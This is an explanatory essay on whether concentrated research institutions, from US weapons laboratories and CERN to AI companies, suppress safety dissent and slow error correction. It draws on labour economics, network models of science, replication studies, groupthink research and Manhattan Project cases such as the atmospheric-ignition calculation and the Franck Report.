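# Do large research institutions suppress safety concerns? Dissent and error correction in national laboratories, big physics and AI companies

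## What would it mean for a research institution to suppress a safety concern?

Some research needs machines, money or secrecy that only a few institutions can supply. American physicists design nuclear warheads at two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and particle physicists from around the world share one large collider near Geneva. People who work at these institutions are often the first to notice that a design is dangerous or a calculation is wrong, but they also depend on the institutions for their pay, equipment and professional standing. Does this concentration of a field's people, money and equipment in a few institutions keep insiders from raising unorthodox safety concerns, and does it slow the correction of mistakes?

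People now ask both questions about AI because a handful of companies build the most capable models and employ most of the people who can examine them closely. Some proposals would concentrate the work further in a single project, often modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme.

### Laboratories and collaborations

A national laboratory is a large laboratory funded by a government. In the United States, the government usually owns the site and hires a university, nonprofit organization or company as a contractor to run it. In a briefing for Congress, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo (2026) traces the arrangement to the Second World War, when the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to build the atomic bomb. Many people thought federal employment rules were too rigid to attract good scientists, and a contractor could set its own pay. A contract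 runs for up to five years, but the sponsoring agency can keep renewing it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964.

According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* page, the department is responsible for 17 national laboratories and can replace a contractor without much disruption to the laboratory. A scientist may therefore stay at the same laboratory while the employer changes. Contractors run all but one of the 17, and the researchers there are not federal employees, as Higinbotham points out in slides on the system. Laws that protect civil servants therefore do not automatically cover them.

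These laboratories can access government information that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, according to Gallo, they must be objective and independent and fully disclose their activities to their sponsoring agency. The government therefore expects independent advice from these laboratories while also deciding every few years whether to renew their contracts.

Much of the work at the weapons laboratories is secret, and the staff who do it need a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. Critics among them risk prosecution if they take classified evidence to a newspaper or an outside expert. If they lose their clearance, they can no longer do the job, even if their employer wants to keep them.

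A physics collaboration is the formal body of hundreds or thousands of scientists who run one experiment and publish together. The two largest, ATLAS and CMS, run experiments at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Most members work for universities in dozens of countries, so the collaboration cannot fire them, but it controls access to the data, the list of authors and the right to present results in its name.

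### Dissent, suppression and error

Dissent is an institution member's open disagreement with its technical or policy position. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act, inside or outside the institution. An engineer who argues in a design meeting that a valve will fail is dissenting, and becomes a whistleblower if they then send the test data to a regulator.

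Suppression means stopping people from stating, hearing or investigating a concern, whether or not the concern is correct. Retaliation means penalizing someone for raising a concern. In a 1999 survey of attacks on dissident scientists, the social scientist Brian Martin uses "suppression" for both, and his list of methods runs from censorship and withdrawn funds to punitive transfer, dismissal and blacklisting. He reserves "repression" for physical force such as imprisonment and torture. The distinction between suppression and retaliation is useful because either can happen without the other. For example, a manager can bury a report but promote its author, or dismiss a critic after the warning has reached everyone who needed it.

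Employers rarely describe their actions as suppression, and some critics really are bad at their jobs. Martin therefore suggests testing for a double standard by checking whether the institution treated the dissident differently from colleagues with similar records. He also looks at where the criticism went, since a scientist who thinks a colleague's claim is wrong would normally say so to the colleague or in a journal, and a complaint to the colleague's boss looks more like pressure.

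Martin's example is Melvin Reuber, a pathologist at a US government cancer research centre whose studies linked pesticides to cancer. In 1981 the centre's director, who had earlier given Reuber the highest commendations, sent him a severe reprimand, and its substance soon appeared in an industry newsletter. A lawsuit later revealed that pesticide interests had complained about him to the National Cancer Institute. This sequence makes suppression likely but doesn't prove it, and Martin concedes that no single case can be proved. The test works best on dismissals, which are uncommon and leave records. It works badly on rejected papers and grant applications, because reviewers turn down most of them for ordinary reasons and seldom publish those reasons.

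Concerns can also go unaddressed without anyone acting against them. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a cohesive group come to agree without weighing alternatives, which can occur even if none of them feels threatened.

Error correction means finding and fixing mistaken claims, designs or decisions, whether insiders or outsiders do it. This is separate from how an institution treats its critics. A laboratory may fix a faulty reactor or leave a wrong result uncorrected for ten years, whether its managers punish critics or treat them courteously.

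### Few employers, one funder, the same people

"Concentration" covers three conditions that often occur together but have different effects.

The plainest obstacle to speaking up is a shortage of other employers. A warhead designer who falls out with Los Alamos has only one other American laboratory to apply to. The Treasury Department's *State of Labor Market Competition 2022* (2022) argues more generally that a small group of employers can have much the same power over workers as a single one. The effect depends on whether workers can use their skills elsewhere. *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, 2024) compares workers facing typical employer concentration with workers near the top of the range. The higher concentration cut wages by about 10% in occupations that people find hard to leave, such as nursing, and by about 3% in those they leave easily,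 such as bank telling. The study measured pay, not willingness to speak up, but it suggests that workers' options depend on their skills as well as on the number of laboratories. A programmer at Los Alamos, for example, can apply to more employers than a warhead designer there.

A field can also have many employers but one funder. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* reports that the 41 contractor-run centres in the United States spent $31.8 billion on research that fiscal year, 98.4% of it federal money. According to the agency's table of *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, the Department of Energy supplied about 93% of the federal money at Los Alamos, 79% at Livermore and 99% at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. A scientist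 who moves from Los Alamos to Livermore therefore changes employer but still works at a laboratory funded mainly by that department.

Some evidence suggests that a dominant funder can change what people write without penalizing anyone. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studied American economists after the US government's list of undesirable words came out in early 2025. Economists at universities that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, sharply reduced their use of the listed words in sensitive contexts, especially in work on gender, race and the environment. Dropping a word from an abstract is much less serious than withholding a safety warning, so the result is only loosely relevant to reactors or weapons, but it does show how quickly dependence on one funder can make researchers cautious.

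Lastly, researchers with different employers and funders may still have trained under the same professors, and may write papers together and review each other's work. In such a community, a critic may have a secure job and independent funding and still find that every qualified reviewer shares the assumption in dispute. Network centralization is the degree to which a few researchers account for most of the collaboration ties in a field. Researchers have used network models and measurements of published claims to study whether these close-knit communities correct their errors less well.

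The three conditions call for different remedies. A second laboratory gives a critic another employer, but not another funder if one department pays for both laboratories. Neither another employer nor another funder helps much if the two laboratories send their work to the same dozen experts.

### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for a critic's choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A person who is unhappy with an organization can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes some people stay and argue when they could leave. Critics of the book soon pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate decisions. People can do neither, or they can do both, as three nuclear engineers at General Electric did in 1976 when they resigned together and openly criticized nuclear power.

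Concentration leaves people with fewer places to go, and political scientists disagree about how that affects their complaints. In a formal model by Clark, Golder and Golder, complaints influence a government only when the person complaining could credibly leave and the government needs that person to stay. People who cannot leave know this and keep quiet. Leonard Schoppa objects in *Taking Voice Seriously* that the model skips the stage at which people organize. Those who cannot escape a bad policy have the strongest reason to band together, and their protest also gives the government information it lacked. He concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible, and less well across the wide range in between, where leaving is too hard to be a useful threat and people are not desperate enough to organize.

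Schoppa's curve describes citizens and states, and he offers it as a theory that still needs testing. Two differences make collective protest, the hopeful extreme of his curve, less likely inside a laboratory. A laboratory can dismiss its critics more easily than a government can expel its citizens. Collective protest also needs many people to share a grievance, and an unorthodox safety concern usually starts with one or two. A lone technical critic with nowhere else to work therefore seems more likely to stay silent.

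The best measurement of this effect comes from research on sexual harassment complaints. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) asked whether American workers report harassment less when losing a job would hurt more. They could not observe unreported cases, so they looked at the quality of the charges that workers filed with the responsible federal agency. If frightened workers come forward only with the strongest cases, the share of charges that the agency finds to have merit should rise. That share rose with unemployment. It also rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to comparison states, when North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and shortened the period of payment. The mechanism, fear of a dismissal that one cannot afford, does not depend on the subject of the complaint, although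 harassment differs from a disputed calculation and a senior physicist has resources that most of these workers lacked.

If a laboratory's dissenters all find good jobs elsewhere, its managers may stop hearing their concerns, even though the laboratory has not silenced them. Hirschman observed, in a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to give their most uncomfortable critics a way out.

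### Four questions to ask of any case

Accounts of famous dissenters tend to combine several judgements: the critic was brave, the institution was cruel, and events proved the critic right. We can separate these judgements by asking four questions.

- Did someone able to act hear the concern?
- Did the person who raised it suffer a penalty?
- Was the concern technically right?
- Who settled it?

*Whistleblowing and research integrity* (Devine and Reaves, 2016) describes the case of Franz Gayl, a science adviser to the US Marine Corps. The Marine Corps sent Gayl to Iraq in 2006, when mines were the main cause of casualties among troops in vehicles. Vehicles that could withstand the mines had sat in warehouses for 19 months. The people who first heard Gayl's concern did not act on it, and his Pentagon briefing on the problem was cancelled. He went to Congress, which did act, and then to the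 press. The vehicles arrived after public hearings. Gayl's superiors suspended him, sent him for psychiatric examinations, took away his security clearance for a time and fired him. Seven years later the Marine Corps settled with him and gave him a commendation. Later Pentagon research supported him on the technical point, finding the new vehicles 14 times more effective than the old ones.

Few cases are that clear, because the answers vary independently. A critic can be mistreated and wrong. Martin counts both continental drift and theories about the origin of AIDS among the areas where established scientists shut out divergent views. Geologists eventually accepted continental drift. One of the AIDS theories held that a contaminated polio vaccine had carried the virus into people in the 1950s. Geneticists refuted it by dating the virus's arrival in humans to decades before the vaccine. Martin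 warns that suppression of one side does not make that side correct. A critic can also be treated well and ignored, and someone who looks only for retaliation will miss cases where managers convene a review, thank the engineer, file the memorandum and then build the project as planned.

Technical correctness is the hardest of the four to judge, especially for warnings about unlikely events. An engineer who gives a reactor a one in a hundred chance of a serious accident may be right even if it runs safely until it closes. An accident also does not show that everyone who predicted trouble was right, since some of them will have predicted a different failure. An independent experiment or an outside inquiry with access to the data is therefore better evidence of whether a critic was right than the verdict of the managers the critic accused or the critic's own memoirs.

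### The cases that nobody recorded

Historians can study only the disputes that left a record, and two large groups of cases leave almost none. The first is errors that were quickly fixed, as when a physicist finds a mistake in a colleague's calculation and the colleague corrects it the same afternoon. The second is concerns that were completely silenced, because the person never spoke, spoke once and gave up, or wrote a memorandum that is still classified. Leaving out the successes makes institutions look worse than they are, while leaving out the silencings makes them look better, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

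Martin thinks the documented cases of suppression are only a fraction of the total, because all the parties often prefer to keep a case quiet. Published cases tend to involve dismissals and prominent people. He also noticed that almost none of the known attacks on critics of pesticides were on scientists who worked for pesticide companies. He thinks those scientists knew the likely consequences of open criticism and avoided it, while scientists in universities and government had enough protection to speak out, and so were attacked. If he is right, known cases can be fewest where employers have the most control over their scientists. In a survey Martin cites of 70 senior Australian environmental scientists, more than half believed that speaking out could endanger a scientist's career or funding.

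Collections by advocates have the opposite bias. Devine and Reaves work for the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, and they chose people who had made a difference, so nearly all the critics they describe turn out to be right. Their historical claims also need checking. They say Copernicus and Galileo challenged a belief that the earth was flat, but neither man's dispute was about that.

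Dahl and Knepper could estimate how much workplace harassment goes unreported. Anonymous surveys suggested that at least 1 in 28 American workers experienced harassment in a year, while only 1 in 11,000 filed a formal charge. No comparable survey covers safety concerns in nuclear laboratories over the past eighty years. The surviving cases can therefore show how warnings got through or failed to, and which people and rules affected the outcome, but not how often concerns were suppressed. The most useful cases have records made for another purpose, such as committee minutes, declassified correspondence and accident investigations, because these preserve objections that dissenters never made public.

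## Do tightly connected research communities correct their errors less well?

People who check each other's work can all miss the same error if they share the same assumptions.

Suppose three people check a design, and each misses any given error 40% of the time. If they work independently, the probability that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

Now suppose the three trained together and 30% of errors fall in a blind spot they all share, such as a faulty assumption in the textbook they learned from. None of them catches those errors. For each checker's overall success to stay at 60%, each must catch 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%, of the other errors, and so misses about 14% of them. The chance that all three miss one of these is 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.3%. Over all errors, the chance that nobody notices is

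0.30 + (0.70 × 0.003) ≈ 0.302, or about 30%.

That is nearly five times the figure for independent checkers, although every checker catches the same share of errors. The like-minded trio would probably look more reliable to a manager, because all three reach the same verdict on 74% of errors, against 28% for the independent trio. Hiring more people from the same background barely helps. Ten independent checkers would together miss about one error in 10,000, while ten who share the blind spot would still miss 30%. Replacing one of the like-minded trio with an outsider who catches 60% of every kind of error cuts the share that all three miss to about 13%. This is the basic case for a second weapons laboratory or a second detector at CERN, provided that its staff do not share the first group's assumptions.

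The percentages are invented, and nobody knows how large the shared blind spots in a real field are.

### How sharing results can kill a good idea

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it is probably better try it, while the other two keep using the old treatment and so learn nothing about the new one from their own work.

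The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6. The researchers share both results, so everyone's odds shrink to four ninths of what they were. Even the most optimistic researcher's belief falls from 0.66 to 0.46. All four now use the old treatment, and since nobody is testing the new one, they get no new evidence that could change their minds. When the new treatment is better, both trials go against it 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the colleague's trial, that researcher's belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and another round of tests would have followed.

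Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal had devised:

1. Each agent starts with a random belief about whether the new method is better. It is, but the agents do not know that.
2. Each agent uses the method that seems better and observes how well it works.
3. Each agent updates by Bayes' rule on its own results and those of its neighbours in the network.
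4. The agents repeat this until they have all returned to the old method, or until they are all more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each agent hears from two neighbours, with a wheel, in which one agent is also connected to everybody, and a complete network, in which everybody hears from everybody else. The ring reached the right answer most often and the complete network least often. An unlucky run of results reaches everyone at once in a complete network, but in a ring it discourages a few neighbours while the others carry on testing. The complete network was much faster, though, because favourable results also spread slowly around a ring.

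Among all possible networks of six agents in this model, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible connections that exist. Sparser networks did better. Centralization, the extent to which some agents have far more connections than others, made no difference.

### Why the result holds only for hard problems

Zollman's two methods were almost equally good, with the old one working 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with a wider range of settings. With ten agents, the ring's advantage over the complete network shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when agents collected more data in each round or when the community was larger. With 100 agents, the ring found the right answer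 in 100% of runs but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the complete network found it in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds.

So sparse communication helps only when a small group with little data is comparing options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is better for some researchers to keep testing the unpopular option, or for the whole community to demand more data before dropping it. They were blunter in the abstract of their 2016 preprint, where they called reduced connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman (2025), reviewing the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the benefit depends on how difficult the problem is.

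Many safety disputes resemble the difficult cases. A reactor fault that causes an accident once in several thousand years of operation produces almost no data, and few people are qualified to judge it. For a long time, the dangerous design performs as well as the safe one. A field that has decided a design is safe may also stop running the tests that could show otherwise, as happens in Zollman's example. The model is therefore worth taking seriously for safety questions, but the resemblance does not show that any real institution has made this mistake.

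The best-known historical example of harm from too much communication has not held up well. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method that could not detect the kind that causes ulcers. In the usual account, the medical world believed Palmer and gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the responsible bacterium in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Its early supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, other laboratories could not repeat their results, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt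 that historians will easily find a better example.

Experiments with people give mixed results. Zollman's review lists several in which groups searching for the best solution to a puzzle sometimes did better when they saw less of each other's work. But in one study on that list, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 people and found that the well-connected groups did better, even on a problem meant to favour sparse networks.

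What colleagues tell each other may matter as much as how many colleagues are sharing. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated agents who weighed two theories of burning, phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory that replaced it. Eight agents measured the gas that a burning sample takes up, on which the theories agree, and eight measured the change in its mass, on which they disagree. When the agents shared only what they expected under each theory, the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. By analogy, an engineer who circulates revised estimates but not their doubts about the accepted explanation might change nobody's mind. But the simulated agents keep receiving evidence whatever they believe, so they cannot fall into Zollman's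 trap, and more sharing is less dangerous for them.

### Checking 51,292 claims about drugs and genes

The largest measurement comes from biomedicine. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene in human tissue with data from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots exposed cells to thousands of compounds and measured how the genes responded. They could check 51,292 claims, from 3,363 articles, this way. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' result went in the same direction.

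The published claims agreed with the robots' results 55.6% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from random matching. For most drugs and genes, though, the robots' results were inconsistent across cells, doses and durations, so Danchev and colleagues concentrated on the 41% of effects that were consistent. Among these, claims reported in a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance. The best-supported claims, averaging about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often than chance, so repeated study does, on the whole, separate true claims from false ones.

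They then asked whether it matters who does the repeating, which they could study only for the 2,493 claims with more than one paper. For each claim, they measured centralization with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero if every author wrote the same number of papers about the claim, and it rises as a few authors account for more of them. They also measured social independence, which is highest when the papers about a claim have no authors in common.

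Claims were less likely to replicate with greater centralization (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48) and more likely to replicate with greater social independence (odds ratio 6.31, 95% confidence interval 4.07 to 9.79). The 2018 preprint gives the same figures. Each ratio compares the odds of replication at the top of the measured range with the odds at the bottom. For example, if a claim from the least centralized community had a 75% chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), a claim from the most centralized community would have a 52% chance (odds of 1.08 to 1).

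Both ratios come from models that each include only one measure. When Danchev and colleagues put all seven measures into one model, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of what the others had predicted. The 6.31 is therefore not an additional effect on top of the 0.36. A claim with many supporting papers, all from a centralized community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

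Two papers on the same claim also agreed more often if they shared an author (98.9% of the time) than if they did not (88.9%). The like-minded checkers in the opening example have the same problem, since they agree more often but are right less often. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that, in general, as scientists work more closely together, they trust each other's results more, but those results become less likely to replicate.

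The study's press release implied that centralization causes the weaker results, by predicting that decentralized collaboration would make findings more robust. A statistics blog post, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, suggested instead that outside laboratories may prefer to repeat results that already look solid, so fragile claims stay with the group that first made them. Evans replied that outsiders cannot know in advance which claims are right, and that a laboratory is more likely to hold back results that contradict its earlier work. Danchev agreed that the findings show an association but do not establish a cause.

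Evans's reply is plausible, but the agreement figures do not settle whether it is right. A laboratory that repeats an experiment with the same cells and technique should usually get the same answer, even if its members are willing to contradict their earlier results. They could all miss the same error without anyone suppressing dissent.

A smaller study from another field shows a similar pattern. Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, examined 86 replications of experiments on how people read charts and other visual displays. Independent teams reported results inconsistent with the original in 14 of 60 studies (23.3%), compared with 1 of 26 (3.8%) for teams that included an original author. Liang and colleagues reject a causal reading of this difference. Original authors might be reluctant to contradict themselves, or they might know details of the procedure that outsiders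 get wrong.

Drug-gene research also differs greatly from work on warheads or particle colliders. Most of the drug-gene papers describe experiments that another laboratory could repeat fairly cheaply, whereas nobody can build a second large collider to check a single result. The preprint, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018), acknowledges that some claims need one massive collaboration, such as the Human Genome Project or the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. The published title omits "big science". The study measured whether the same few people studied a claim repeatedly, but not whether they shared an employer or a funder, so its results provide little evidence about those two kinds of concentration.

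### Groupthink

Irving Janis's theory of groupthink is a different explanation of why close groups make mistakes. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he examined American foreign policy disasters, above all the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, had written to Kennedy opposing the plan but said little against it in the meetings, and later regretted not saying more. Janis argued that members of a cohesive group value agreement so highly that they censor their own doubts, take silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. The danger is greatest when the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader has already announced a preference and its members are under stress.

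Janis's theory of groupthink describes the Bay of Pigs meetings well, but experiments give it only weak support. Matie Flowers (1977) set up teams with high and low cohesion and trained their leaders either to invite discussion or to push their own view. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Cohesion, which Janis considered the main cause of groupthink, had no reliable effect. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) had readers rate historians' accounts of government decisions, including several of Janis's cases. Poor procedures and group insulation predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion did not.

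Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993) reviewed the research on groupthink and concluded that most of the support for the theory came from case studies of known disasters. Such studies cannot show how often friendly, loyal groups make good decisions. Janis did include successes, such as Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis with many of the same advisers, but he knew the outcomes when he chose the cases. The theory's claims about leadership and procedure have the best support. A laboratory director who announces the answer before a review begins is more likely to cause trouble than friendship among the staff.

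Groups can also reach a wrong consensus without any social pressure. One way is what economists call an information cascade, which Zollman's review illustrates with a bag of mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, and then they take turns announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth and have drawn two blue and one red, but the first three people all said red. The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so your draw at best cancels out theirs, and the later announcements add slightly more evidence for red. You sensibly say red, and so does everyone after you with a similar draw. The group can therefore choose the wrong colour even if the marbles they drew, counted together, favoured the right one.

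The cascade starts because people announce their conclusions but not their evidence, even though nobody here is timid or biased. It would not start if everyone showed their marbles. In a safety review, asking each engineer to present the evidence before anyone gives a verdict might have a similar effect, with very little effort.

### Sincere and assigned critics

Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

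Nemeth's earlier work suggested that dissent helps people think even when the dissenter doesn't give them the answer. In an experiment with Julianne Kwan (1987), people looked at strings of letters and named the first word they saw. Some then learned that most of the others in their group had read a word backwards, while others learned that only one person had. Later, everyone tried to find as many words as they could. Those who had heard about the lone backward reader found more, because they tried reading in several directions, while those who had heard about a majority tended to copy its method. If the result carries over to technical work, a critic whose worry is mistaken can still lead colleagues to look in places they had ignored.

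In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates in small groups discussing a personal injury case. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. This held even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. In a related experiment published the same year, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Nemeth's explanation is that people take an objection more seriously when the person making it believes it and risks unpopularity by saying so.

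A devil's advocate is still better than no critic. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that decision makers did better when someone criticized an expert's plan than when they received the plan alone. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, whom many groups do not have.

All these experiments used short tasks with little at stake, and most participants were students. Nemeth mainly counted and rated ideas, which is easier than finding out whether a group avoided a disaster. The results nevertheless suggest that assigning someone to argue the unpopular view at each review cannot fully replace people who actually hold it. A laboratory also needs to keep those people, which will be easier if disagreeing does not put their jobs at risk.

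## What happened to objections inside the atomic and hydrogen bomb programmes?

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had many sincere critics. In 1942 one of its physicists worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and in 1945 dozens of others objected to dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. In 1949 the government's senior nuclear advisers opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The first objection raised a technical question that a calculation could answer, while the other two were about policy.

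### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of theorists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos. They discussed a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world.

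Oppenheimer took a train east to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men discussed the problem at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that it needed further experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, did the calculation. Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and had quickly convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer when Oppenheimer returned. Bethe had never believed in the danger. In a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus, he said that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered going to Michigan.

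At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski for a more careful treatment. In 1946 the two of them and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a classified report, LA-602. They compared two rates:

1. **Energy gained from fusion.** Two nitrogen nuclei can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) when they fuse. Nobody had measured how often they do so at high temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately assumed a rate that was probably too high.
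2. **Energy lost as radiation.** The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

They called the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain the "safety factor". Burning can sustain itself only if this factor falls below 1. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, but is still about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, according to the abstract reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke say a bomb heats the air to a few million. The abstract also describes energy passing from electrons to light, a loss that would stop the reaction in a larger fireball.

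LA-602 dates from a year after the first test, so it may not match the argument the physicists relied on in July 1945. Its conclusion is also less certain than its abstract, saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable".

Oak Ridge did that work in the early 1950s, using an accelerator it had built to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. The nuclei fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the true margin was larger. Alexander Zucker, one of the young experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody had directly told them why the measurements were needed. Because they did not know about the danger, they could not suggest a better way to test for it.

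Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously but criticizes how they checked it. No outsider reviewed the calculation, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to work. Ord thinks that a second team should have analysed the problem independently and that another should have made the strongest case against proceeding. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb yielded about three times the 5 megatons its Los Alamos designers expected. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-7, would contribute nothing.

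The comparison with Bravo is only partly fair, because the Bravo designers left out a reaction that mattered, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the reaction they feared. But exaggerating one reaction does not protect against overlooking another, and LA-602 mentions the remote possibility of some other kind of burning. A second team would have been most useful for finding an overlooked reaction.

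The answer also did not reach everyone who needed it. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. In 1959 Compton discussed the episode with the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the odds of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated odds were slightly lower. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million.) Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any chance of catastrophe. Physicists later had similar trouble explaining tiny probabilities when people asked whether colliders could destroy the world.

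Still, the project did investigate the worry, because Teller belonged to the small group that could judge the question, a colleague could test it with only a few pages of physics, and checking it threatened nobody's authority. The answer was also the one everybody wanted, so the episode doesn't show how the project would have treated a calculation that gave a reason to stop.

### Who was allowed to know what

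General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, limited each person's knowledge to what their task required, a policy called compartmentalization. Thousands of workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Oppenheimer won an important exception at Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss each other's technical problems at a weekly colloquium, but discussion between sites was much harder.

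There was a strong case for secrecy. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in Paris not to publish their work on chain reactions. They published anyway, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and begun a military project. Szilard had more success in the United States, where physicists kept graphite's suitability for reactors secret. The Germans measured graphite wrongly and used heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged Germany's only supply. Ord, who tells both stories, adds that Soviet scientists did publish accurate graphite measurements, which the Germans apparently failed to notice. Despite the secrecy, Soviet spies obtained detailed designs.

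Withholding information also delayed the correction of mistakes. By Ord's account, the American programme went two years without considering fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb needs to explode properly. British scientists had worked this out and sent the Americans their report in 1941. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away, and the committee's scientists did not see it for months. The idea spread only after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

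### The Franck Report

By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on reactors and plutonium, and some of its scientists had time to think about what would happen next. Germany surrendered in May, which removed the reason many of them had joined. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that on 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on nuclear policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Compton briefed his staff the next day, and a burst of activity followed.

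Seven of the scientists, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, formed a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, they argued that a surprise attack could make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union impossible to prevent. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and to use it on Japan later only if the United Nations and the American public approved.

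Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June, and Stimson referred the question to the Interim Committee's Science Panel, which consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Its members reported that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the weapon, and said they themselves had no special competence in political or military matters. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

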